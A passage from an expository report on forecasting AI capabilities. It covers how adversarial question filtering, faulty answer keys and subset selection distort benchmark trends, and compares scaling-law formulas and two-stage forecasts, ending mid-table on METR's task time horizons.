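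BIG-Bench Hard applies its filter to whole tasks. The best models had already beaten the average human rater on 65% of the tasks in BIG-bench, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the rules that reduced more than 200 tasks to 23. These rules excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or any scoring method other than multiple choice or exact match. They also excluded every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. The models of the time therefore scored below that average on the remaining tasks by construction, though they could still answer many of the individual questions.

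Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from more than a hundred subjects, has the strictest rule for screening questions. Contributors first tried each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). They also tried questions without images on two more OpenAI models. A short-answer question advanced to human review only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could advance even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 70,000 attempts produced 13,000 questions that advanced. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, which gave contributors a strong incentive to find questions that models failed.

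At launch, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say the low scores are partly a result of the benchmark's design, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

### What the filter does to a trend

In an invented example, contributors submit 1,000 questions, and the organisers drop the 500 that model A answers correctly. Model B also answers 500 of the 1,000 correctly, including 100 that A gets wrong. Models C and D are newer and correctly answer every question that A does, plus others.

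| Model | Score on all 1,000 | Score on the 500 kept | Wrong answers, before and after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (used in the filter) | 50% | 0% | 500, 500 |
| B (equally good, not used) | 50% | 20% | 500, 400 |
| C (newer) | 70% | 40% | 300, 300 |
| D (newer still) | 85% | 70% | 150, 150 |

A's score of 0% doesn't measure its ability, because A would score 0% however capable it was. The filter also doubles the percentage-point gains from A to C and from C to D, and it makes B appear far ahead of A, although the two are equally good.

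Dropping questions that a model would have got right doesn't change how many it gets wrong, so C makes 40% fewer errors than A on either set. For models that know everything the filter models knew, log error is therefore a better scale than accuracy for comparing trends on filtered and unfiltered tests, but it doesn't help with B.

ARC-Challenge can be used to measure how much a system's score drops when that system was used to filter the questions. Clark and colleagues reran their search program with a different collection of text and tested several neural networks. The last column below averages each system's two test scores, weighted by the number of questions.

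| Program | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search (used in the filter) | 1.0% | 74.5% | 50% |
| Word association (used in the filter) | 2.0% | 77.8% | 53% |
| Search with different text | 20.3% | 62.6% | 49% |
| DGEM, a neural network | 27.1% | 59.0% | 48% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25% |

The two versions of the search program do almost equally well on the full set of questions, but they are 19 points apart on ARC-Challenge. Nearly all of that gap must come from the filter.

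The filter also lowers the scores of programs that resemble the ones used in it. The second search program scored below random guessing on ARC-Challenge, probably because, as Clark and colleagues suggest, the same wrong options looked attractive in both text collections. Most of the neural networks also began with a text search, which partly explains why they did no better than chance. The filter removed questions on which obvious word associations lead to the right answer and kept those on which they lead to a wrong one. This may also explain why Krajewski and colleagues' tiny language models did worse than blind guessing on ARC-Challenge and better on ARC-Easy.

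The penalty for models used to filter the questions is harder to see in Humanity's Last Exam. On questions without images, o1, which was used in the filter, scored 7.8%, while o3-mini, which wasn't, scored 13.4%. But o3-mini was also newer, and DeepSeek-R1, which wasn't used in the filter either, scored only 8.5%.

Scores on such a benchmark can also rise by chance when models are retested, through the same regression to the mean that may have affected GPT-4's easiest problems. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and tries each once. It fails about 800, which become the benchmark. When it tries those questions again, its score rises from 0% to about 20%, though the model hasn't improved. Phan and colleagues attribute the above-zero scores of the models in their filter to this kind of inconsistency. Because they retested those models before publishing,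 the launch scores already include this rise, so it can't account for later gains. If a benchmark instead used the filter results as its starting point, the first retest would show false progress.

### How fast the scores rose

Scores have risen quickly on filtered benchmarks and on some that are hard for other reasons. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which are unrelated to ARC-Challenge, are designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

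| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 27.1%, March 2018 (DGEM) | 93.7%, 2024 (Llama 3 70B) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics questions without images | 15.3%, early 2025 (o3-mini) | 47.3%, September 2026 (GPT-5.6-Sol, with tools) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, May 2025 (o3) | 95.8%, November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | under 1%, March 2026 (leading models) | 70.3%, November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
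| ARC-AGI-3, set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100%, November 2026 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The early ARC-AGI scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The later ones come from ARC Prize, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

On ARC-AGI-3, the same model gained about 30 points from a change in how the test was run. The other roughly 70 points of the rise came in eight months on the standard set-up and are much better evidence of progress. The set-up can also affect which model appears to be ahead, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard one, more than Astra. Faulty questions can't explain the low scores at launch, because people could solve all of the test's environments.

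A forecaster can separate progress from the filter's penalty on Humanity's Last Exam by comparing models that weren't used to filter the questions. Grok 2 scored 3.2% on the questions without images. *ReThinker* (2026) reports about 25.4% for Grok 2's successor, Grok 4. A direct penalty on Grok 2 can't explain the difference, but the filter may have lowered its score indirectly if it tended to fail the same questions as the models used for filtering.

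In the 2026 physics tests, GPT-5.6-Sol had tools, which complicates the comparison. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.0% without any, so most of the rise from 15.3% seems to have been possible without them. Phan and colleagues had also checked the questions that models answered only when they could search, and removed those that were easy to find on the web. Removing them limits how much a search tool can help.

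When Phan and colleagues published the exam, they thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In September 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol was still just short of 50% on the physics questions, and the main reason seems to be the questions themselves.

### Why the last unsolved questions are often faulty

A question with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong. A filter that keeps the questions models fail will therefore keep nearly all such questions, and their share of the kept questions grows as models solve more of the others. In another invented example, 50 of 1,000 submitted questions are faulty, and no model gets credit for them.

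| Stage | Faulty | Sound | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Kept, because the filter models failed them | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| Unsolved by a model that solves 80% of the sound ones | 50 | 38 | 57% |
| Unsolved by a model that solves 90% of the sound ones | 50 | 19 | 72% |

Human review can break this pattern, but it is slow for expert questions. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if it would take more than five minutes. Before release, the organisers had experts check two samples of 200 questions, and after release they paid for reports of errors. They estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions, and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health.

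Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found many more faults in the physics part. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 questions without images, and physicists examined the 98 it never got right. They did the same for samples of 100 questions from three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, with one or five attempts per question.

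| Benchmark | Apparent failures | Faulty question or key | Correct answer marked wrong | Real model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

One question about the apparent angles between stars had an official answer of −√2, although the requested ratio can't be negative. The author made a mistake in the last line, and the model's answer, 2 − √2, was right. Many of PHYBench's errors came from a marking program that gave no credit for algebraically equivalent answers, such as *P*/(3√6) instead of √6*P*/18.

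At least 43% of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam are faulty by this count, compared with 13% to 26% in the other three samples. One would expect a filter to have this effect, but original research-level questions are also harder to write and check than textbook exercises. The filter can't explain the gap between 43% and the organisers' 15.4%, because both figures describe questions that had already passed it. Physics may be worse than other subjects, or the two groups may have used different standards. The organisers let question writers defend their answers, while Ansari and colleagues' reviewers saw an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which could have swayed them towards the model. Two people reviewed 84 of the physics questions and disagreed on 24, which a third review settled. In 13 of those 24 cases, the choice was between a faulty question and a real model error.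 Even if all 13 were model errors, faulty questions would still account for most of the 98 failures.

Ansari and colleagues report that dropping the 86 faulty questions raises GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Almost all of this rise comes from dividing by fewer questions, since the model earned the equivalent of about 96 correct answers on the original 202 questions and 91 on the remaining 116. The new set also favours GPT-5.6-Sol, because 104 of the 116 questions were kept because the model had already solved them, and nobody checked those for faults. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 6 points to 14. The corrected score is probably more accurate than the original, but a forecaster shouldn't combine it with uncorrected scores in one series.

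Repairing questions gives better evidence than dropping them. Experts reviewed all 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and liquids, whether or not the model had solved them. They repaired 29 and excluded one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on nearly the same set.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how faulty questions can be mistaken for a limit on a model's ability. It has 500 real software problems, and a solution must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%,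 the tests checked for features missing from the description.

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. At 80.9%, a model fails about 96 problems, so if it failed all 82 faulty ones, only 14 of its failures would be on sound problems. But models solve some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software. When prompted, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the original fixes. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that coding ability had levelled off, and further gains might have come from memorization. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it reported that scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

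A benchmark can be difficult without excluding questions that models can solve. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for the hardest unpublished problems they could provide, as long as the answers were easy to check and hard to guess, and kept problems that AI could solve. With tools and web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and GLM 5.3 solved 21. Several of Astra's answers were first marked wrong, but each time the experts found an error in their own solution, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

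The one problem that Astra failed was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues concede that their solution somewhat exploits the wording. No other model solved it either. If they had kept only the problems that Astra failed, the benchmark would have contained one odd question, and every model they tested would have scored 0%. If they had done this before the experts corrected their solutions, it would also have contained several problems with wrong answer keys.

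### Small subsets chosen to save money

Evaluators also use earlier models' results to choose questions when they want to make testing cheaper. They test a new model on a small subset of a benchmark and estimate its score on the whole. One way to choose the subset is to group questions that earlier models tended to get right or wrong together, and keep one from each group.

This method can fail badly for a model that is better than all the earlier ones. Suppose earlier models always failed the same 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions. Because their results on those questions are identical, the method may group all 300 together and keep only one to represent them. A new model solves the other 700 and half of the 300, for a true score of 85%. Its estimated score will be either 70% or 100%, depending on whether it gets that one question right. A random sample of 100 questions would usually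 come within about 4 points of the true score.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 methods for estimating a model's benchmark score from a subset of the questions, using 19 benchmarks. For new models similar to those used to fit the methods, a simple method beat most of the others. It takes a random sample of questions and predicts the model's results on the rest with a regression fitted to earlier models' answers. But all the methods depended on that similarity. For models stronger than any used for fitting, the estimates became much worse, and few methods beat the average score on a random sample.

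Zhang and colleagues also developed a method that corrects the random sample's average using predictions for the remaining questions. It consistently beat the plain average, even for stronger models, but only modestly. They conclude that prediction from subsets fails "just when it is most needed", when someone wants to evaluate a new model of unknown ability.

Newer methods need even fewer answers. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) estimates scores from as few as one or eight questions per task, and can use earlier models' answers even if those models answered different questions. The paper proves that its method is at least as efficient as methods that require all the models to have answered the same questions. The proof doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for a model that can do things no earlier model could.

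Forecasts depend most on the latest and strongest models, but subset estimates are least reliable for those models. If money is short, a random sample of questions, with its ordinary margin of error, is safer than a subset chosen to suit last year's models.

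## Which formula is fitted, and how forecasts for larger models turned out

After choosing and scoring the questions, a forecaster has to pick a formula, and each formula rests on a different assumption about the part of the curve not yet observed.

### Four formulas

In the table, *Q* is accuracy, *C* is training compute and *L* is a loss. The other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates.

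| Formula | Constants | Assumption about larger models |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve in log compute: *Q* = *b* + *a*/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(ln *C* − *m*))) | 4 | Gains shrink in mirror image to the way they grew |
| Power law in −ln(accuracy): −ln *Q* = *A*/*C*^α | 2 | Scores approach 100%, more slowly than they left 0 |
| Exponential in loss: *Q* = *ae*^(*cL*) + *b* | 3 | Loss alone determines the score |
| Broken power law: *Q* = *a* + *bC*^(−*c*₀)(1 + (*C*/*d*)^(1/*f*))^(−*c*₁*f*) | 6 | The curve has one bend, and the small models reveal where |

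The S-curve and the power law both produce an S shape. An S-curve that runs from 0 to 100% is steepest at 50% accuracy, while the power law is steepest at 37% and so climbs more slowly from there. The exponential, which Lourie and colleagues describe as the best case for forecasts from loss, bends in only one direction. It can fit a score whose growth slows down or one whose growth speeds up, but not one that does both.

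The broken power law is the most flexible of the four. On logarithmic axes, *Q* − *a* follows one straight line up to about *d* units of compute and another after that. The parameter *f* sets how gradual the bend between them is. If the bend lies beyond the largest of the small models, the data can't determine *d* or the second slope.

Krajewski and colleagues also tried the broken power law on their held-out larger models. Its average error was 2.5 percentage points, against 2.0 for the simple formula, but each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The simple formula had the lower average because it avoided the largest errors. Its error was 1.9 points on ARC-Easy and 5.6 on GSM8K, against 5.6 and 8.1 for the broken power law. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the broken power law was much better, with an error of 0.4 points against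 2.6. A forecaster who had to choose one formula in advance should probably prefer the simple one, but the margin is small.

The same team extended the simple formula to repeated attempts at coding problems. If *Q* is now pass@*k*, the formula is

ln(−ln *Q*) = ln *A* + α ln *C* + β ln *k* + δ ln *C* ln *k*.

Here α is negative, and the last term lets extra attempts help large models more than small ones. The team fitted the formula to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts and less than 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The average error was 1.1 points on the fitted results and 2.8 on the rest.

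### Forecasting in two stages

The exponential formula does not include compute, so it needs a separate forecast of the loss. Meta used this two-stage approach for its Llama 3 models in 2024, first predicting the log-likelihood of the correct answers from training compute, then converting that to accuracy with an S-curve. Meta applied the method to only one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, which is not enough to show how often it works.

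Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested a similar method on eight benchmarks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training text for each size. They used the ladder to forecast the performance of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models. The 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder, and the 7-billion-parameter model took about 80 times as much.

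The first stage predicts the loss on the correct answers, measured per byte of text, with the same five-constant formula that forecasters use for training loss. The second stage converts this loss to accuracy with a four-constant S-curve. Small models rarely score high enough to show where the S-curve levels off. The team therefore added an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which means the top of each curve is mostly assumed.

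The forecasts had these errors, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Benchmark | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 4.2 |

For half of the benchmarks, these forecasts were excellent over a long range. The two ARC forecasts were much too low, apparently because the fitted formulas underestimated the benefit of a larger model. According to the ARC-Challenge formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss only about 0.05 lower than a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, compared with about 0.3 lower for MMLU. When fitted to the ladder, the ARC-Challenge formula apparently ascribed nearly all further progress to more text.

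The accuracy of the forecasts also depended on how close the ladder's compute was to the target model's. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the smaller target model's, the error on MMLU grew from about 1% of the score to about 12%.

All these scores come from the option-text format, because the ladder models still did no better than guessing when they had to answer with a letter. The team had to forecast letter scores on MMLU from results of the target models' own training. Those forecasts were within half a point. However, they required training the 7-billion-parameter model for about half of its planned steps and the 13-billion-parameter model for about a quarter, which uses up much of the money that the forecast was supposed to save.

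### How the errors of two stages combine

In a two-stage forecast, the error in accuracy is roughly

(slope of the second curve × error in the loss) + error of the second curve.

The slope varies a lot between benchmarks. At the steepest point of each fitted curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss shifts the predicted accuracy by 2.3 points for HellaSwag and 0.5 points for CommonsenseQA. This helps explain why the CommonsenseQA forecasts were tolerable even though the predicted losses were 12% and 18% too low. The fit had put the lowest possible loss for that benchmark at 0.00, which would mean a large enough model could predict every answer with certainty.

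On ARC-Challenge, the errors from the two stages were in the same direction. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the first stage's predicted loss was off by 7.0%, and the second stage's predicted accuracy would have been off by 7.6% even with the correct loss. The combined forecast was off by 16.9%. On the reading test BoolQ, the errors mostly cancelled. The first stage was off by 11.4% and the second by 4.3%, but the final forecast was off by only 1.8%. A two-stage forecast may therefore be accurate even when both stages are inaccurate, which can only be detected by checking each stage separately.

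Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, since they help determine accuracy. The conversion from loss to accuracy became more precise on average, but the new loss varies so little that tiny errors in predicting it can cause large errors in the accuracy forecast. On PIQA, which has two options per question, the loss is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that gets 83% right. The error in the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU rose from 0.6 points to 9.0.

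Forecasts based on loss on ordinary web text were surprisingly accurate. Their published errors across the eight benchmarks average about 2.0 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger, both lower than the main method's. Most of the improvement came from the two ARC tests, while forecasts for MMLU and HellaSwag got worse. The team still recommends using the loss on correct answers, partly because MMLU and HellaSwag have many more questions and so give more reliable results. That argument is sensible, but nobody could have known which loss would give better forecasts before the large models were finished.

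### One stage or two?

The two teams disagree about whether the intermediate step is useful. Krajewski and colleagues used their own models to compare their direct formula with two-stage forecasts.

| Method | Average error on fitted models (root mean square, points) | Average error on larger models (mean absolute, points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Direct, broken power law | 0.7 | 2.0 |
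| Two-stage, straight line from loss to accuracy | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Two-stage, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 1.7 | 4.7 |

The errors for the two direct formulas are somewhat lower here than the 2.0 and 2.5 points given for the twelve benchmarks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It attributes the poor two-stage results to compounding errors, and adds that the two-stage curves often fitted the small models better than the direct ones did. But by the averages in the table, the two-stage curves fitted worse, so some of their disadvantage may come from a poor fit to the small models' results.

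Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and the amount of training text, the average error rose above 30 points. Forecasts got worse on only four of the eight benchmarks, so the error on those four must have averaged more than 50 points.

The number of constants probably explains most of this disagreement. The direct formula that failed has seven, which Bhagia and colleagues had to estimate from the final scores of 16 models. Krajewski's team had only two to estimate and dozens of models to use. With the two-stage method, Bhagia and colleagues could also fit the second curve to far more data, because they could include about 1,400 checkpoints from the small models' training. A direct formula with few constants looks like the better choice when there are many small models trained with one recipe, but the checkpoints may make the extra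 stage worthwhile when there are only a few models.

### Scores that follow none of the formulas

All of these tests used benchmarks on which larger models did better. Lourie and colleagues examined a wider set of 46 tasks, which Gadre and colleagues had used in 2024, and found regular trends on only 18. They sorted the other 28 into five groups according to whether, as loss improved, scores fell, changed direction, showed no trend, rose suddenly or were too noisy to interpret.

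An S-curve might fit some of the sudden rises. Lourie and colleagues still count them as irregular because they were asking whether a forecaster could have predicted the scores from the flat part of the curve, which is hard to do. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula because it can describe an S shape, but they left out most of the flat part by dropping runs that scored within five points of chance.

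The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie and colleagues examined models trained on two datasets, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on text from C4, models trained on either dataset had the same HellaSwag scores at the same loss. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, and the C4 models looked better when it was measured on code. This is probably because C4 consists of ordinary web pages while RedPajama also includes code, and training on code lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily helping it answer questions in conversation.

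A trend can be hidden when the models tested cover only a narrow range of losses. BoolQ scores seemed unrelated to loss in one group's results, which covered such a range, but a trend appeared over the wider range in the other group's results. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might likewise look regular with larger models or a wider range of losses.

A clear trend can still reverse, as the decline in accuracy on Hindsight Neglect did with GPT-4. In this test, models are asked whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. An S-curve or a simple power law fitted to the earlier models would have predicted a further fall, because neither can change direction. The broken power law can, but only if the data already include the turning point.

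### Why the records conflict

If the Krajewski study had drawn its twelve benchmarks at random from a pool in which 18 of 46 tasks scale regularly, the chance of all twelve scaling regularly would have been about one in two million. This figure is only a rough guide because the two studies define success differently, but luck clearly doesn't explain the gap between their results.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the difference. Krajewski's twelve benchmarks are mostly well-known tests on which scores had been rising with scale for years. The 46 tasks include some from BIG-bench, many of which test unusual skills. Krajewski and colleagues warn that scores on mixtures like BIG-bench may improve in steps or sometimes get worse. Their appendix also includes results for MMLU, which is not among the twelve.

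The training data matter too. Krajewski and colleagues trained their main models on a mixture that included code and mathematics. When they trained another series on C4 alone, its scores on coding and maths tests stayed at chance. They fitted their formula only to the eight benchmarks on which this series scored more than ten points above chance, and the fit was good. If they had included the other four, they would have reported success on eight out of twelve.

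The successful forecasts are still useful. A developer who knows that scores on a benchmark have improved steadily with a particular training recipe can reasonably expect the trend to continue for a model several times larger. But the forecasts' success rate doesn't apply to new benchmarks, which often test the abilities that safety evaluators worry about most.

How large the errors look also depends on the scale. On LBPP, a coding test, Krajewski's forecasts missed by 1.5 points on average, which was 13% of the score because the large models scored around 11%. On SciQ, a science test, the error was 0.5 points, but scores were above 90%, which left little room for a larger error.

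Forecasters can also get a better record by averaging over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error rate over 17 tasks because single tasks were too hard to predict. If each of 17 forecasts has an independent error of 8 points, the error of their average is only about 2 points. But the errors are often related. Both of the ladder's ARC forecasts were too low, for example, so averaging them would have helped little. A safety evaluator also can't tell from a good forecast of the average whether a particular ability will appear.

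### Choosing benchmarks with little noise

Some researchers now select benchmarks for predictability. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's noise as the variation in a model's score over its last few training checkpoints, divided by the average score. It defines signal as the gap between the best and worst scores of several models trained with similar compute, divided by their average score.

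Noise limits how accurate forecasts can be. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied within a 1.7-point range. A forecast that lands within a tenth of a point of the final checkpoint's score on such a benchmark is partly lucky, because stopping training slightly earlier would have given a different score.

A related problem is using small models to predict which of two training collections will produce the better large model. Across benchmarks, the share of correct predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio of signal to noise, while signal and noise on their own predicted it poorly. Noisier benchmarks also had larger errors in forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 30 tasks, with a correlation of 0.65 between noise and error.

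That second correlation may be somewhat inflated, because Heineman and colleagues divide both the noise and the forecast error by the model's score. Suppose a score varies by 0.5 points and a forecast misses by 2 points. If the model scores 10% on the benchmark, the noise is 5% and the error is 20%. If it scores 80%, they are 0.6% and 2.5%. Low scores therefore raise both figures, even if noise has no effect on the forecast.

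Bhagia and colleagues had reported an even stronger link on ten benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.82 between the noise in the loss and the error of the second stage for the 7-billion-parameter model. That correlation depends almost entirely on WinoGrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error. Without WinoGrande, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.33, which could easily arise by chance with nine benchmarks.

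The team left WinoGrande and BoolQ out of its main results because they were noisy. This didn't make the method look better than it was, since the average error for the smaller target is about 6% of the score with or without these two benchmarks.

Heineman and colleagues also report subsets of benchmarks that have a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full benchmark, sometimes with fewer than half of its questions. These subsets improved both kinds of prediction. Selecting a subset seems harmless for comparing two training recipes, provided that it still tests the relevant ability, but it changes what the forecaster is predicting in a forecast of capability.

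When Krajewski and colleagues tried to predict each model's total MMLU score from its score on a single subject, sociology explained 99% of the variation between models and professional law explained none. A forecaster who kept subjects like sociology and dropped those like professional law would get a much cleaner curve, but it would be of little use for predicting whether a larger model could answer questions about law. Xu and colleagues at least converted their forecast for selected questions back into one for the full benchmark.

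Forecasters can also reduce noise without dropping any questions. Averaging over a model's last few checkpoints consistently improved predictions in Heineman's tests. Larger benchmarks help too. Scoring answers by the probability the model assigns them, instead of as right or wrong, also helps if a forecast of that probability is enough.

### Results from 2026

The first stage of a two-stage forecast is less reliable than commonly thought. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied their hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, the usual formula for loss was not visible in the results. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and an accurate curve required 256.

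Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. So if a developer tries the same few settings at every size, the small models will probably fall further short of their best than the larger ones. The fitted curve will then be too steep, and the forecast for a much larger model too optimistic.

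Long extrapolations remain uncertain even with good tuning. The team fitted the formula several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of the lowest possible loss varied widely.

This uncertainty can change which model design a forecast favors. The team compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through the network. One version did better at every size near the data. When the team let each version have its own lowest possible loss, the fitted curves eventually crossed, and the other version appeared to do better at very large sizes. The curves didn't cross when the team fitted the same runs but assumed the same lowest loss for both versions.

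With well-tuned models and plenty of data, forecasts of loss can still be very accurate. Bu and colleagues predicted the loss of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active at a time. They used smaller Microsoft models, the company's formula for final loss, and 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints, all three from the first quarter of its training. The forecast covered a 130-fold increase in compute and came within 0.3% of the final loss. According to Microsoft's formula, the loss should fall from about 0.95 to 0.80 over that range, so the error is much smaller than the change.

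For benchmark scores, the same paper offers weaker evidence. It fits a power law to the log-odds of HellaSwag accuracy, and the curve closely matches the models it was fitted to. HellaSwag is also one of the easiest benchmarks to forecast, with the least noise of the ten in the ladder study. In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues wrote that reliable scaling laws for benchmark scores were still missing. They recommend comparing designs by loss instead, which works as long as the training data stay the same, because models with the same loss then tend to have the same abilities. A developer can use this method to choose between two architectures, but not to predict what those abilities will be.

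Most of these formulas describe models straight after their initial training on large amounts of text. Krajewski and colleagues note that later training, for example to follow instructions, can change benchmark accuracy and may need different formulas. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Bu and colleagues cite work by Khatri and colleagues (2026) on scaling laws for the pass rate in this kind of training. A forecast for a finished product would have to combine such a law with one for the initial training, which adds another source of error.

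### The cases side by side

The errors below are in percentage points of accuracy unless the table gives another unit. They come from different benchmarks and ranges, so a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

| Forecast | Increase in compute beyond the fitted models | Questions, tasks or runs kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on HumanEval (2023) | At least 1,000 times | 149 of 164 problems, with the result plotted for 23 | Close on the plotted group, too high on the easiest group |
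| GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect (2023) | No registered forecast | One task | GPT-4 reversed the earlier decline |
| Model ladders, Bhagia and colleagues | About 80 and 200 times | Eight benchmarks, after dropping two noisy ones | Mean errors 3.8 and 4.2, worst 11.1 |
| Clustering-On-Difficulty, Xu and colleagues | About 27 times | Questions that improve steadily, then converted to the full benchmark | Mean error 1.6 with an outside model as anchor, 2.7 without |
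| Direct power law, Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times | Twelve benchmarks, without runs close to chance | Mean error 2.0, worst 5.6 |
| Hinted forecast of GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000 times | All questions, with help from a stronger model | Within 3, while an ordinary S-curve was 13 too low |
| Re-examination of 46 tasks, Lourie and colleagues | No held-out forecast | All 46 tasks | Regular trend on 18 |
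| Loss of MAI-Base-2, Bu and colleagues | About 130 times | Loss only, with three early checkpoints of the target | Within 0.3% of the final loss |

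## Forecasts by calendar date: task length, success threshold and changing test sets

Governments and companies usually want forecasts to give a date, but models reach the top of the scale on most benchmarks long before a forecast several years ahead can be checked. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR avoids the problem by replacing the score with the length of the tasks a model can complete, which has no upper limit. Epoch AI instead puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that new tests can replace old ones.

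### From success rates to task length

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them and uses the time they take as the measure of difficulty. Each model then attempts every task several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits an S-curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

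ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β log₂(*h*/*t*).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time task length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is 0 and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

METR originally put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%. Going from 137 minutes down to 25 takes 2.45 halvings, so the slope of the logistic curve, β, is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.57 per halving. The curve then predicts GPT-5's success rate at any task length.

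| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
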